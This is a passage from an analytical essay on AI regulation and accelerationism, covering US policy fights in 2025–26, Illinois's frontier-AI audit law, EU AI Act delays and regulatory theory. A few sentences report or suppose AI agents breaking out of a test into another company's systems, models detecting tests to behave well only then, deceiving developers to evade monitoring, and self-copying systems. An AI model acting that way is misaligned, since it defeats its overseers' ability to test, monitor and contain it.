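Eighteen days after the framework appeared, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was remarkably good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals and banks run on software full of undiscovered flaws, so a tool that finds these flaws quickly could help an attacker shut down a hospital or bank. Federal agencies became uneasy and began to intervene.

By May 2026 the White House had prepared an order that would have given the government some oversight of powerful new models, though without a licensing system. It then put the order on hold. Unnamed sources told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had persuaded the White House to drop it. The three reportedly found allies among economic officials and the vice president's staff, whom Semafor calls "the accelerationist crowd".

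OpenAI supported the order, according to one of the sources, and was also trying to get states to pass rules. The White House had reportedly told the company to go ahead. Five months earlier, Trump had set up a task force to sue states for passing such rules.

An order on frontier models did follow in June. By the end of that month, however, AI executives were complaining about the government's ad hoc decisions. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a Politico report that the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Executives said these decisions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, and asked for formal rules. Many people in the industry had donated to Trump because he promised to leave AI alone.

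### Rules or improvisation

A company may reasonably prefer a strict rule to an unpredictable official. Suppose a rule makes every new model wait 60 days for tests. Without the rule, officials let three out of four models go ahead immediately and hold the fourth for 160 days. The average wait is then 40 days, but a company can't tell customers when its model will arrive, and it may suspect that officials held the fourth model because they disliked its developer. A company can also cite a published rule in court.

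The executives' complaint makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Constantin's account is second-hand, and the executives had an interest in describing the government's decisions as chaotic. They were also comparing controls they had experienced with proposals that Biden never put into effect. Settled rules don't prevent improvisation, either. Biden's officials changed the export rules for chips several times while his AI order was in force, because the chips kept changing and companies kept finding new ways around the rules.

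The industry also caused some of the improvisation. In May, Musk and Zuckerberg helped stop an order that would have been a step toward a settled procedure. OpenAI had backed the order, so it had more right to complain in June than they did.

Accelerationists might also learn from these months that removing a rule doesn't remove the government's reasons for wanting control, or most of its power. Without the rule, the government may end up intervening case by case, as it did when Mythos alarmed officials and they fell back on export law and pressure.

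This case only moderately supports Land's claim that institutions act too late. Officials intervened within weeks, much faster than a legislature could have passed a law. But they were controlling companies' releases, which is easier than controlling the AI systems themselves. In July, AI agents still broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

### Washington in September

By September 2026 some of the industry had changed sides. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI were calling for the race to slow down. Trump dismissed the new warnings as the work of "negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Sacks answered that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down without getting Washington to restrain their competitors. His allies suspected the largest companies of wanting rules that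 would lock in their lead.

Sacks's reply tests the companies' sincerity but doesn't answer their argument. A fish farmer on Alexander's lake can sincerely want everyone to filter and still lose money if he is the only one who does.

Basu thought Congress was unlikely to agree on anything substantial before 2029. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. John Thune, a Republican senator, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wanted companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Trump could also veto any bill that Congress passed. Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Mike Rogers, an ally of Trump who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that development must slow down.

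On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence", the Associated Press and Forbes reported. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has standards and checks but lacks the third part of regulation, enforcement, because nobody can compel a company that fails. It may still have some effect, since an audit can embarrass a company in front of its customers and insurers. It was also odd for Trump to sign the accord if he thought the warnings wouldn't come true.

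### What was accelerationist about it

If accelerationism means building AI quickly under few binding rules, US policy in 2025 was mostly accelerationist, and the attempted ten-year bar on state AI laws was the clearest example. The measures look less alike when one compares the rules they would remove with the powers they use.

| Measure | Rules it would remove | State power it uses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
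| January 2025 order | Agency actions under Biden's order | Little | Binds federal agencies |
| Ten-year bar | State AI laws | Preemption, broadband money | None; the Senate removed it |
| Action Plan | Federal rules that hinder AI | Land, energy, exports, chip controls, purchasing, tests | Recommendations to agencies |
| December 2025 order | State laws, if courts agree | Lawsuits, conditions on grants | Binds agencies, not states |
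| March 2026 framework | State laws in three areas | Preemption | None unless Congress acts |
| Interventions of mid-2026 | None | Export controls, a managed launch | Case by case |
| September 2026 accord | None | Persuasion | Voluntary |

Apart from the January order, the measures depend heavily on the government's power to lease out property, buy products, go to court and control what crosses the border. Land treats the state as something that slows the process, but under the Action Plan the state does more to speed it up than to slow it. Officials also direct the process, since they want data centres in America and fewer advanced chips in China.

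The closest statement to Land's view in the record is Sacks's remark, quoted by Smith, that trying to stop technology "is like ordering the tides to stop" and that "we might as well be the leader". Sacks treats the process as unstoppable but thinks a country can lead it. As with the railway through the valley, the only open question is then who benefits. This gives Sacks a reason to compete with China, but he can't use it to decide whether a state should let people sue a chatbot's maker.

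By the test for a policy position, the administration does fairly well on instruments and badly on its goal. "Dominance" has no figure or date, so supporters can always say that America is winning or that it needs to try harder. Officials also did not announce beforehand what would make them change course. To their credit, they did change course after Mythos, but companies then had to guess what the next change would be.

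### The evidence for influence

Ji Weidong (2026), in *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), makes a much larger claim about the policy's origins, arguing that accelerationism entered the centre of power in the White House in January 2025. In his view, the House bill with the ten-year bar, the Action Plan and the March framework all reflect e/acc "more or less", and the mass dismissal of federal employees partly put Yarvin's idea of the state as a company into practice. The essay is an opinion piece, and its title ends with a question mark. Ji is a law professor in Shanghai who wants AI research to consider the future of law and the state, so an account in which philosophy drives policy suits his argument. He also writes from China, which American officials name as their main rival.

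Ji has some evidence that people near Trump had contact with Yarvin or his ideas. Citing press reports, he says Yarvin was a prominent guest at a right-wing publisher's ball for Trump's inauguration. Vance, who has known Thiel since 2011, has publicly said he admires some of Yarvin's and Thiel's ideas. Michael Anton, who became head of policy planning at the State Department, took up Yarvin's idea of a Caesar-like leader. This evidence makes it hard to deny that people near Trump knew the Dark Enlightenment and liked parts of it. But it concerns who should rule, and none of it shows anyone using Yarvin's ideas to write AI policy.

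In the January and December orders, Trump cites statutes and other orders but no accelerationists, so the citations don't support Ji's claim of influence. They are also weak evidence against it, because presidents don't cite essays in executive orders. To show influence on a particular measure, Ji would need a draft, a memo or an official's testimony, and offers none for the AI measures.

The remaining link between accelerationism and Trump's AI policy is their resemblance. Andreessen and Trump both want fewer rules, but so do many people who have read neither Land nor Verdon. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) takes Andreessen's manifesto as the representative accelerationist text and argues that such stories can narrow the policies that governments consider. This is plausible, but the paper compares manifestos rather than decisions, so it can't show that this happened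 in Washington.

Rivalry with China explains why officials kept chips from Chinese laboratories. Verdon's physics would have given them no reason to do so, because more intelligence anywhere serves his goal. Rivalry also explains the military's claim on computing power and the later alarm that Mint describes, when officials accused Chinese laboratories of stealing American technology and considered banning their models. Andreessen's manifesto fits the policy better than Verdon's notes do, since he wants America's technology to outmatch its rivals', but military leaders would want that even without his influence.

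Commercial interest explains much of the rest, including Arm's enthusiasm for data centres and the lobbying in May. Companies' interests must have differed, though, because OpenAI supported the order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed. The lobbying is the best-reported case of influence in the record, although the reporting relies on unnamed sources. According to Semafor, the order's opponents made arguments that a trade association could have made, namely that regulation could hold America back against China and slow an industry already short of supplies and energy.

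Free-market thinking is a more obvious source of the policy than e/acc. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limited government, praised the Paris speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technology without asking first. That idea is much older than e/acc. In 1997 Bill Clinton's administration recommended that private companies lead the growth of internet commerce and that governments avoid unduly restricting it.

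### Who uses the word

Land and Verdon accept the label "accelerationist", and Andreessen declares his belief in accelerationism in his manifesto. Officials mostly get the label from journalists. Semafor applies it to White House staff, and Basu to Trump's allies in venture capital. The Business Times opinion article *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?* uses it for everyone who wants "light-touch" regulation, as opposed to people worried about security. Mint uses it for the policy of selling American chips widely abroad. None of the four quotes an official calling himself an accelerationist.

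The journalists' usage helps distinguish two groups in Washington, but it makes a philosophical connection look better established than it is. Ji's account of executives has a similar problem. He reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, and even Musk, are generally seen as important supporters of e/acc. Three months after his essay appeared, Basu listed both men's companies among those whose leaders wanted to slow down.

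## Whether regulators can know enough, act in time and stay independent

People can argue for light regulation without believing in a runaway process. They can say that regulators know too little about AI, act too slowly, and listen too closely to the companies they regulate. Each complaint describes a way a control system can fail. These complaints are much older than effective accelerationism, and legislators can check them against evidence.

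### Regulation as a control system

In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin treated regulation as a control system that needs three parts to work: a goal, information about whether people are meeting it, and a way to change their behaviour if they aren't. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin summarized the argument in *Risk&Regulation* (2001), the magazine of CARR, a research centre at the London School of Economics.

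Hood and his colleagues studied British rules on risks from air pollution to dangerous dogs, and found that parts of the regulatory system were often missing or conflicted with each other. For example, European law set strict limits on pesticides in drinking water, but for years the government didn't enforce them in England and Wales because it wanted to avoid the cost. Parliament passed a law on dangerous dogs based on little more than newspaper headlines. Police constables enforced it briefly, then returned to the traditional view that every dog is entitled to one free bite. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) points out that Hood and his colleagues' book covers regulation in practice as well as on paper. Passing a strict AI law would likewise set a goal without ensuring that anyone enforces it.

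Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, described a limit on every controller in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose a room may be anywhere from 0 to 8 degrees too warm, in whole degrees, and a cooler has three settings that remove 0, 3 or 6 degrees. With the best setting each time, the room ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too warm. Nine disturbances and three responses leave three possible outcomes, and no cleverer use of three settings could leave fewer. To get the temperature exactly right every time, the cooler needs nine settings. In general, if any one response turns different disturbances into different outcomes,

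number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The controller must also distinguish between the disturbances it faces. If the thermometer shows only whether the room is 0 to 2, 3 to 5 or 6 to 8 degrees too warm, a cooler with nine settings does no better than one with three.

A regulator can have fewer responses than there are uses of AI, because it only has to distinguish between cases that need different responses. AI systems write software, advise patients and imitate voices, while a ministry has a few kinds of order and perhaps a few dozen specialists. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry, so he can serve gin to Mrs. B and sherry to either man. In the same way, one law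 against fraud covers both a swindler who imitates a voice with AI and one who writes letters.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds that people often overstate the law by forgetting buffers, which absorb disturbances before the controller has to act. If thick walls kept the room from ever being more than 2 degrees too warm, three settings would be enough. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week has such a buffer, so it depends less on a regulator foreseeing every cyberattack.

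### What officials don't know

Hayek's argument about prices also applies to rules. A manufacturer knows which cans need tin, and a nurse knows which parts of her paperwork a program could safely do. An official who writes a rule for every hospital doesn't know such details, and may forbid something useful that he has never heard of.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned this into a theory of safety in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He began with the example of jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but, done regularly, lowers it overall. If a regulator allowed people to run only after they had proved that each run was safe, more of them would die of heart disease. Wildavsky thought people usually discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He also thought this process builds up the general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and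 spare capacity, that help societies survive unforeseen dangers.

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, applied a similar view to technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. If neither side can prove its case, the inventor may go ahead. That is reasonable for a new kitchen gadget, but it's harder to defend when the inventor holds the evidence. A mother who suspects that a chatbot encouraged her son to starve himself can't inspect the company's test results or other users' conversations. If she has to prove the harm, the company should at least have to disclose what it knows, which would still leave it free to experiment without asking permission.

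David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the regulator's predicament, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. Once they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. In the 1920s, for example, refiners could have dropped lead from petrol with little trouble. By the 1970s the evidence of harm was much stronger, but engines and refineries around the world depended on lead, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

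People on both sides quote the dilemma. Some use the early ignorance to argue for waiting, as Wildavsky would advise, and others use the later entrenchment to argue for acting before anyone is sure. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, worries mainly that investors, data centres and working habits can lock in a course before governments respond, and he wants governments to anticipate this. His paper is a conceptual framework and doesn't test these claims with data. But the history of petrol supports him in one respect, because the early ignorance was never complete and some doctors warned about lead in 1925.

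Collingridge's answer was to prefer choices that are easy to reverse. A hospital that buys an AI system to plan its shifts could store its records in a format that other suppliers can read and keep a few staff who can still plan shifts by hand. This costs money, but the hospital doesn't have to predict how the system will turn out.

Regulators can also look for a sign of danger that is easy to measure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Only a few companies make the chips, and an inspector can count them without understanding the model.

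This sign gets less reliable over time. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months, though the true figure could be from about 5 to 13. Illinois's new AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the estimate is right and the trend continues, a developer who needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations today could build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ about seventeen months later, and the law wouldn't cover that model. Sastry and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing which hardware to control, partly because of such changes. Kembery warns that officials with little information may also regulate too much.

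### Learning from how companies respond

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered another way to regulate without knowing everything. A regulator can't tell in advance which companies will cooperate, but it can start gently and get tougher with those that don't. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid. Officials use persuasion at the wide base, warnings and then fines higher up, and prosecution or loss of a licence at the narrow top.

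Suppose 100 companies are breaking a rule. A letter takes an inspector one day, a formal notice takes five and a court case takes 50. Taking every company to court would require 5,000 days. If 80 companies comply after the letter and 16 more after the notice, the regulator spends 100 days on letters, 100 on notices and 200 on court cases against the last four, for a total of 400 days. The pyramid also gives the regulator more responses to choose from, which it needs under Ashby's law.

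Ayres and Braithwaite insist on a severe penalty as a last resort, because companies take a friendly letter more seriously if they know what could follow. Their regulator also learns from violations, which is fine for late paperwork but a serious weakness if one violation could do irreversible damage.

Liability makes even more use of what companies know. A court can make a developer pay for harm it should have prevented, which gives the developer a reason to find the cheapest precaution, even if no official knows what that is. But companies can't pay more than they have, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a $30 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its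 own expected loss is only $10 million, and it saves money by going without the safeguard. Governments can require insurance for the full amount, if an insurer is willing to sell it. Without that insurance, liability works best for harms that companies can afford.

### Six doublings in two years

The pacing problem is the complaint closest to Land's argument that the time for decisions is shrinking. If an AI capability doubles every four months and a government takes two years to write a rule, the capability will double six times, to 64 times its original level, before the rule is finished.

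This figure doesn't necessarily mean that the danger has grown 64 times. A model that gets twice as good at finding flaws in software may still fail to break into a bank, may succeed for the first time, or may gain nothing because it could already break in. Harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do, and whether the bank has used the same model to repair its software. Herrera argues that capability makes productivity gains possible but doesn't guarantee them, because companies first need the infrastructure and have to reorganize their work. The same is true of many harms, but a criminal may have much less to reorganize than a bank.

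A rule's age matters most when the rule describes a technology. A 30 km/h limit outside a school doesn't have to change when manufacturers build faster cars, because it limits what drivers do. Regulators call a rule outcome-based if it sets a result and lets companies decide how to achieve it. Such rules last longer, but someone has to be able to measure the result. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. AI models may do something similar without anyone telling them to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a "critical safety incident" if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

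The European Union's AI Act gives both sides some evidence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft mostly about particular uses. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties began in stages, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

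Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and education, were supposed to meet the main requirements from 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these stand-alone systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes this postponement as the law's most significant change. The sixteen-month delay is long enough for four more doublings in the example above. The rules for high-risk AI built into other products, or used as a safety component in them, now start in August 2028.

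FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the extra time is meant to ensure that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities are in place before enforcement begins. In Hood's terms, the EU had set its goals but hadn't finished the other two parts of the control system. People who think governments can't keep up can fairly cite this, along with the delay to regulatory sandboxes, which are meant to help regulators learn faster by letting companies try out AI under official supervision. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, reports that governments now have until August 2027 to set them up.

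The amendment itself passed quickly, though. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and it became law about eight months later. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the ban. The amendment also expands the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lawmakers can evidently act within months on a narrow harm that nearly everyone condemns, but they find it much harder to specify what makes a hiring system fair enough.

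Whether the delay was a failure or a sensible correction depends partly on what regulators do with the sixteen months. Enforcing a duty before anyone had agreed how to measure compliance would have produced a lot of paperwork and perhaps little safety. But a company that prepared in time has paid for work its rivals can now put off, and next time it may wait to see whether the deadline holds.

Legislators can also write rules that officials can update, an approach often called adaptive regulation. The AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold for the most capable general-purpose models without a new law. In Illinois, large developers will have to review their safety plans every year and publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days of making it. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of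 death or serious injury. From 2029 the state's emergency management agency will also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends, though only the legislature can rewrite the law.

### Whether regulators work for the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, a theory known as regulatory capture. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 million customers $2 a year and brings five companies $20 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any customers will write a letter to save $2. Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States where farms had more trucks tended to allow heavier ones, while the railways, which competed with trucks, had an interest in keeping the limits low. Organized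 interests had evidently influenced the rules, although they often opposed each other.

In 2026 opponents of a slowdown made the same accusation against the leading AI companies. Yaël Ossowski, deputy director of the Consumer Choice Center, wrote in Townhall that the slowdown OpenAI and Anthropic wanted would shut out competitors and protect a "duopoly". He noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked for a narrow exemption from competition law to let the top companies coordinate limits on progress.

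He is right to worry about the exemption. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and two companies that set the pace for everyone could easily choose a pace that suited themselves. It would be safer for a public body to set any limit after hearing from smaller competitors and customers. But a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. A lock maker profits from a law that requires shops to fit good locks, but those locks may still keep burglars out.

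A slowdown's effect on competition also depends on its design. Suppose the leader's model scores 10 and improves by 1 point a month, while a rival's scores 6 and improves by 2. The rival will catch up in four months. If a government halves everyone's rate of progress, catching up takes eight months, which benefits the leader. If it instead caps every model's score at 10, the rival catches up in two months, sooner than it would with no rule. Ossowski treats every slowdown as if it would work like the first rule. He also says that open models, which anyone can download and run, already handle more than a third of businesses' AI use. A limit on only the largest new models might not affect most of that use.

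Companies also use their influence to weaken or delay rules. According to CARR, the transport lobby delayed the application of European air quality rules by several years. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* says that lobbying by the German chancellor preceded an exemption for machinery in the EU's AI amendment, though a wiki is weak evidence. In Washington, Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly helped stop an order on powerful models. Anyone who distrusts new rules because companies may have captured the regulator has equal reason to distrust decisions not to make rules.

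Regulators need expertise as well as independence, and the people who understand a technology best often work for the companies that sell it. A paper prepared for the Bristol Inquiry, which investigated the deaths of babies after heart surgery in an English hospital, describes this problem in medicine. Professions that regulate themselves have the expertise and can gather information cheaply, but outsiders are often suspicious of the arrangement.

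### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois tried to get both expertise and independence by requiring private audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on safety and reporting by large AI developers, but Illinois was the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

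The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could adopt the same arrangement for AI without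 employing many more experts itself.

A larger problem is that the auditors will check each company against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A laboratory could write a modest safety plan, follow it perfectly and pass. The Illinois law does specify topics that the plan must cover, and companies have to publish their plans, so critics can compare them. The law is therefore much stronger on gathering information than on setting goals.

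The Illinois law is also weak on changing behaviour. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company with $500 million takes in $1 million about every eighteen hours. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Ayres and Braithwaite would say that its enforcement pyramid lacks a severe sanction at the top. A damaging audit might still cost a company more in lost customers or more expensive insurance than the fine would.

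The audits don't begin until January 2028, about nineteen months after the legislature passed the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes this as time to develop auditing skills, much as the EU is waiting for its standards. Both cases suggest that governments could save time by training inspectors and designing tests before agreeing on the rules, since they would need much the same skills whichever rules they chose.

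OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about its effects on open-source developers, according to the Particle News summary *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Stigler would expect large companies to support a rule that small ones can't afford. If an audit costs $2 million, that is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.004 percent for one with $50 billion. The smallest companies don't have to hire an auditor, so the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for a company that has just crossed the threshold. The law may therefore protect the leaders from their nearest challengers more than from start-ups.

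As a further remedy for capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to receive the same information as the regulator and take part in the negotiations, so that somebody would notice if officials became too friendly with the industry. Illinois does only part of this. The public can read the audit report, but the company may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Even the attorney general sees a redacted version. The company must explain what kind of information it has removed, but if it removes too much, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows.

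### Regulation and innovation

People who accept all these remedies may still object that regulation slows useful inventions. Their usual example is Europe, which has strict digital rules and few large technology companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024) that the rules aren't the main reason Europe has so few. She points to a market still divided by national laws and languages, a shortage of venture capital, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and difficulty attracting talented immigrants. The timing supports her case, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants before the EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018.

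Bradford shows that Europe could keep its rules and still do much more for innovators, but not that the rules do no harm to innovation. In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps they studied in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the missing apps may have made their money by misusing people's data, so losing them wasn't entirely bad. But others might have become useful, and it's hard to know how much people would have benefited from apps that were never written.

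The EU made a similar judgement about its AI rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the amendment was meant to reduce the regulatory burden as well as fix problems with implementing the act. Privacy rules apply to millions of small developers, and the AI Act also reaches many companies that only use AI, while the Illinois audits apply to a handful of very large companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois now amount to a national standard, because those few companies sell everywhere. Unless Congress overrides the states, a start-up in Ohio that builds an app on one of these companies' models will therefore use an audited developer's model without having to hire an auditor itself.

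## The cost of delay against the risk of irreversible harm

Delaying a medicine by a year does more obvious harm than never writing an app, because some of the patients it would have saved die in the meantime, although nobody can say which ones. Andreessen calls such deaths murder, but the argument for speed depends only on the claims that AI will save lives and raise incomes, and that delay postpones both.

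About 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If AI could prevent even a small share of those deaths, a short delay could mean many people die who would have lived. Delay would also lower incomes. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year without AI and 4 percent with it, a year's delay leaves people about 2 percent poorer in every later year, because they never make up the missed growth. For a family living on $5,000 a year, that is $100 in the first year and more as its income rises. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from getting AI sooner.

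What people lose by delaying AI depends on which kind they delay. A pause in training the largest models need not hold up a program that reads medical scans. Bostrom himself notes that if specialized AI or ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for more powerful AI. The argument also leaves out what people might gain by waiting.

### What waiting can buy

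A council that leaves a wetland alone this year can still build a car park on it next year, but once it has built the car park it can't easily restore the wetland. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, this difference gives waiting a value of its own, which economists call option value.

In an invented example, a new technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and yielding a benefit of 100, and a 20 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 300. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10.

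- Adopting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.
- If people wait and find out the truth, they adopt the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.
- If they wait, learn nothing and adopt it anyway, they get 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12.

If *p* is the chance of learning the truth during the year, waiting is worth 12 + 60*p*, which is more than 20 when *p* is above about 13 percent. A year of research with a one-in-seven chance of settling the question would therefore justify the wait.

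If waiting cost 20 instead of 10, the chance of learning would have to be above 27 percent to justify the wait, and if it cost more than 75, even certainty of learning wouldn't be enough. Someone who expects AI to save millions of lives a year is in effect arguing that the cost of delay is high. Reversibility matters just as much. If people could switch back and limit the loss to 50, adopting now would be worth 70, and waiting would be better only if the chance of learning were above 80 percent.

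Governments can also raise *p* by paying for tests and hiring people who understand the results. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, recommends building that capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology.

### If only use teaches

Accelerationists can reply that people learn nothing from a year of waiting, because the faults of a technology appear only when people use it. Wildavsky said much the same about safety in general. If they are right, *p* is zero for anyone who merely waits, so waiting is worth 12 and adopting now is better. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached a similar result in a formal model in 2025. He found that if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, this generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

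But people can also try a technology in a few places first. Suppose they use it in a tenth of the economy for a year, which risks only a tenth of the loss and saves a tenth of the cost of waiting. If the trial reveals the truth, it is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30, or about 67, compared with 20 for adopting everywhere at once. If they learn nothing from it and then adopt the technology everywhere, they get about 13. The trial is therefore better than immediate adoption if it has more than a 13 percent chance of revealing the truth, the same threshold as before. Anyone who believes that people learn most about a technology by using it should expect the trial to meet that threshold.

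A limited trial works badly when the harm can spread beyond it. A hospital can switch off a faulty scheduling program, but nobody can recall a model that anyone can download, or a system that has copied itself onto other people's computers. If the trial puts the whole 300 at risk, it is worth only about 13 even when it reveals the truth, because by then the loss has happened. Some knowledge is irreversible too. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that research can't be undone, since "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." In these cases people need to learn from tests on a contained system before anyone outside the laboratory uses it.

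A trial can also miss harms that appear only on a large scale. If a hundred offices replace their clerks with AI, the clerks can find work elsewhere and the government loses little tax revenue. Such a trial doesn't show what would happen if every office did the same, which is the case Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

### Precaution on both sides

Many laws deal with uncertain harm through the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under its strong form, nobody may start a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe.

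Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because inaction carries risks too. A regulator who applied it to an AI that reads scans would have to forbid the program, since it might miss tumours, but also forbid the ban, since tired doctors miss tumours too. Sunstein thought the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear the harm a new thing might do more than the harm they already live with.

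This is a good reply to anyone who treats delay as automatically safe. It is less effective against the weak form of the precautionary principle, which lets people compare the downsides of each option. Sunstein also thought that when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can put sensible probabilities on them, governments could reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case, as long as that didn't mean giving up too much.

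Advanced AI may fit that description, since expert estimates of the risk vary enormously. In the invented example, adopting now has a positive expected value if the chance of danger is below 25 percent and a negative one if it is higher. The expected value is 80 at a 5 percent chance and -60 at a 40 percent chance. An official who can't tell which probability is closer to the truth has a strong reason to find out before doing anything permanent.

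Deaths from delay are also irreversible, but survivors can still change the policy, whereas nobody can after an extinction. However, a delay can become permanent if a temporary ban leads officials and voters to oppose ever lifting it.

### Why a faster technology might need a slower start

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model waiting to learn across a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. People learn about the risk just by seeing time pass without a disaster.

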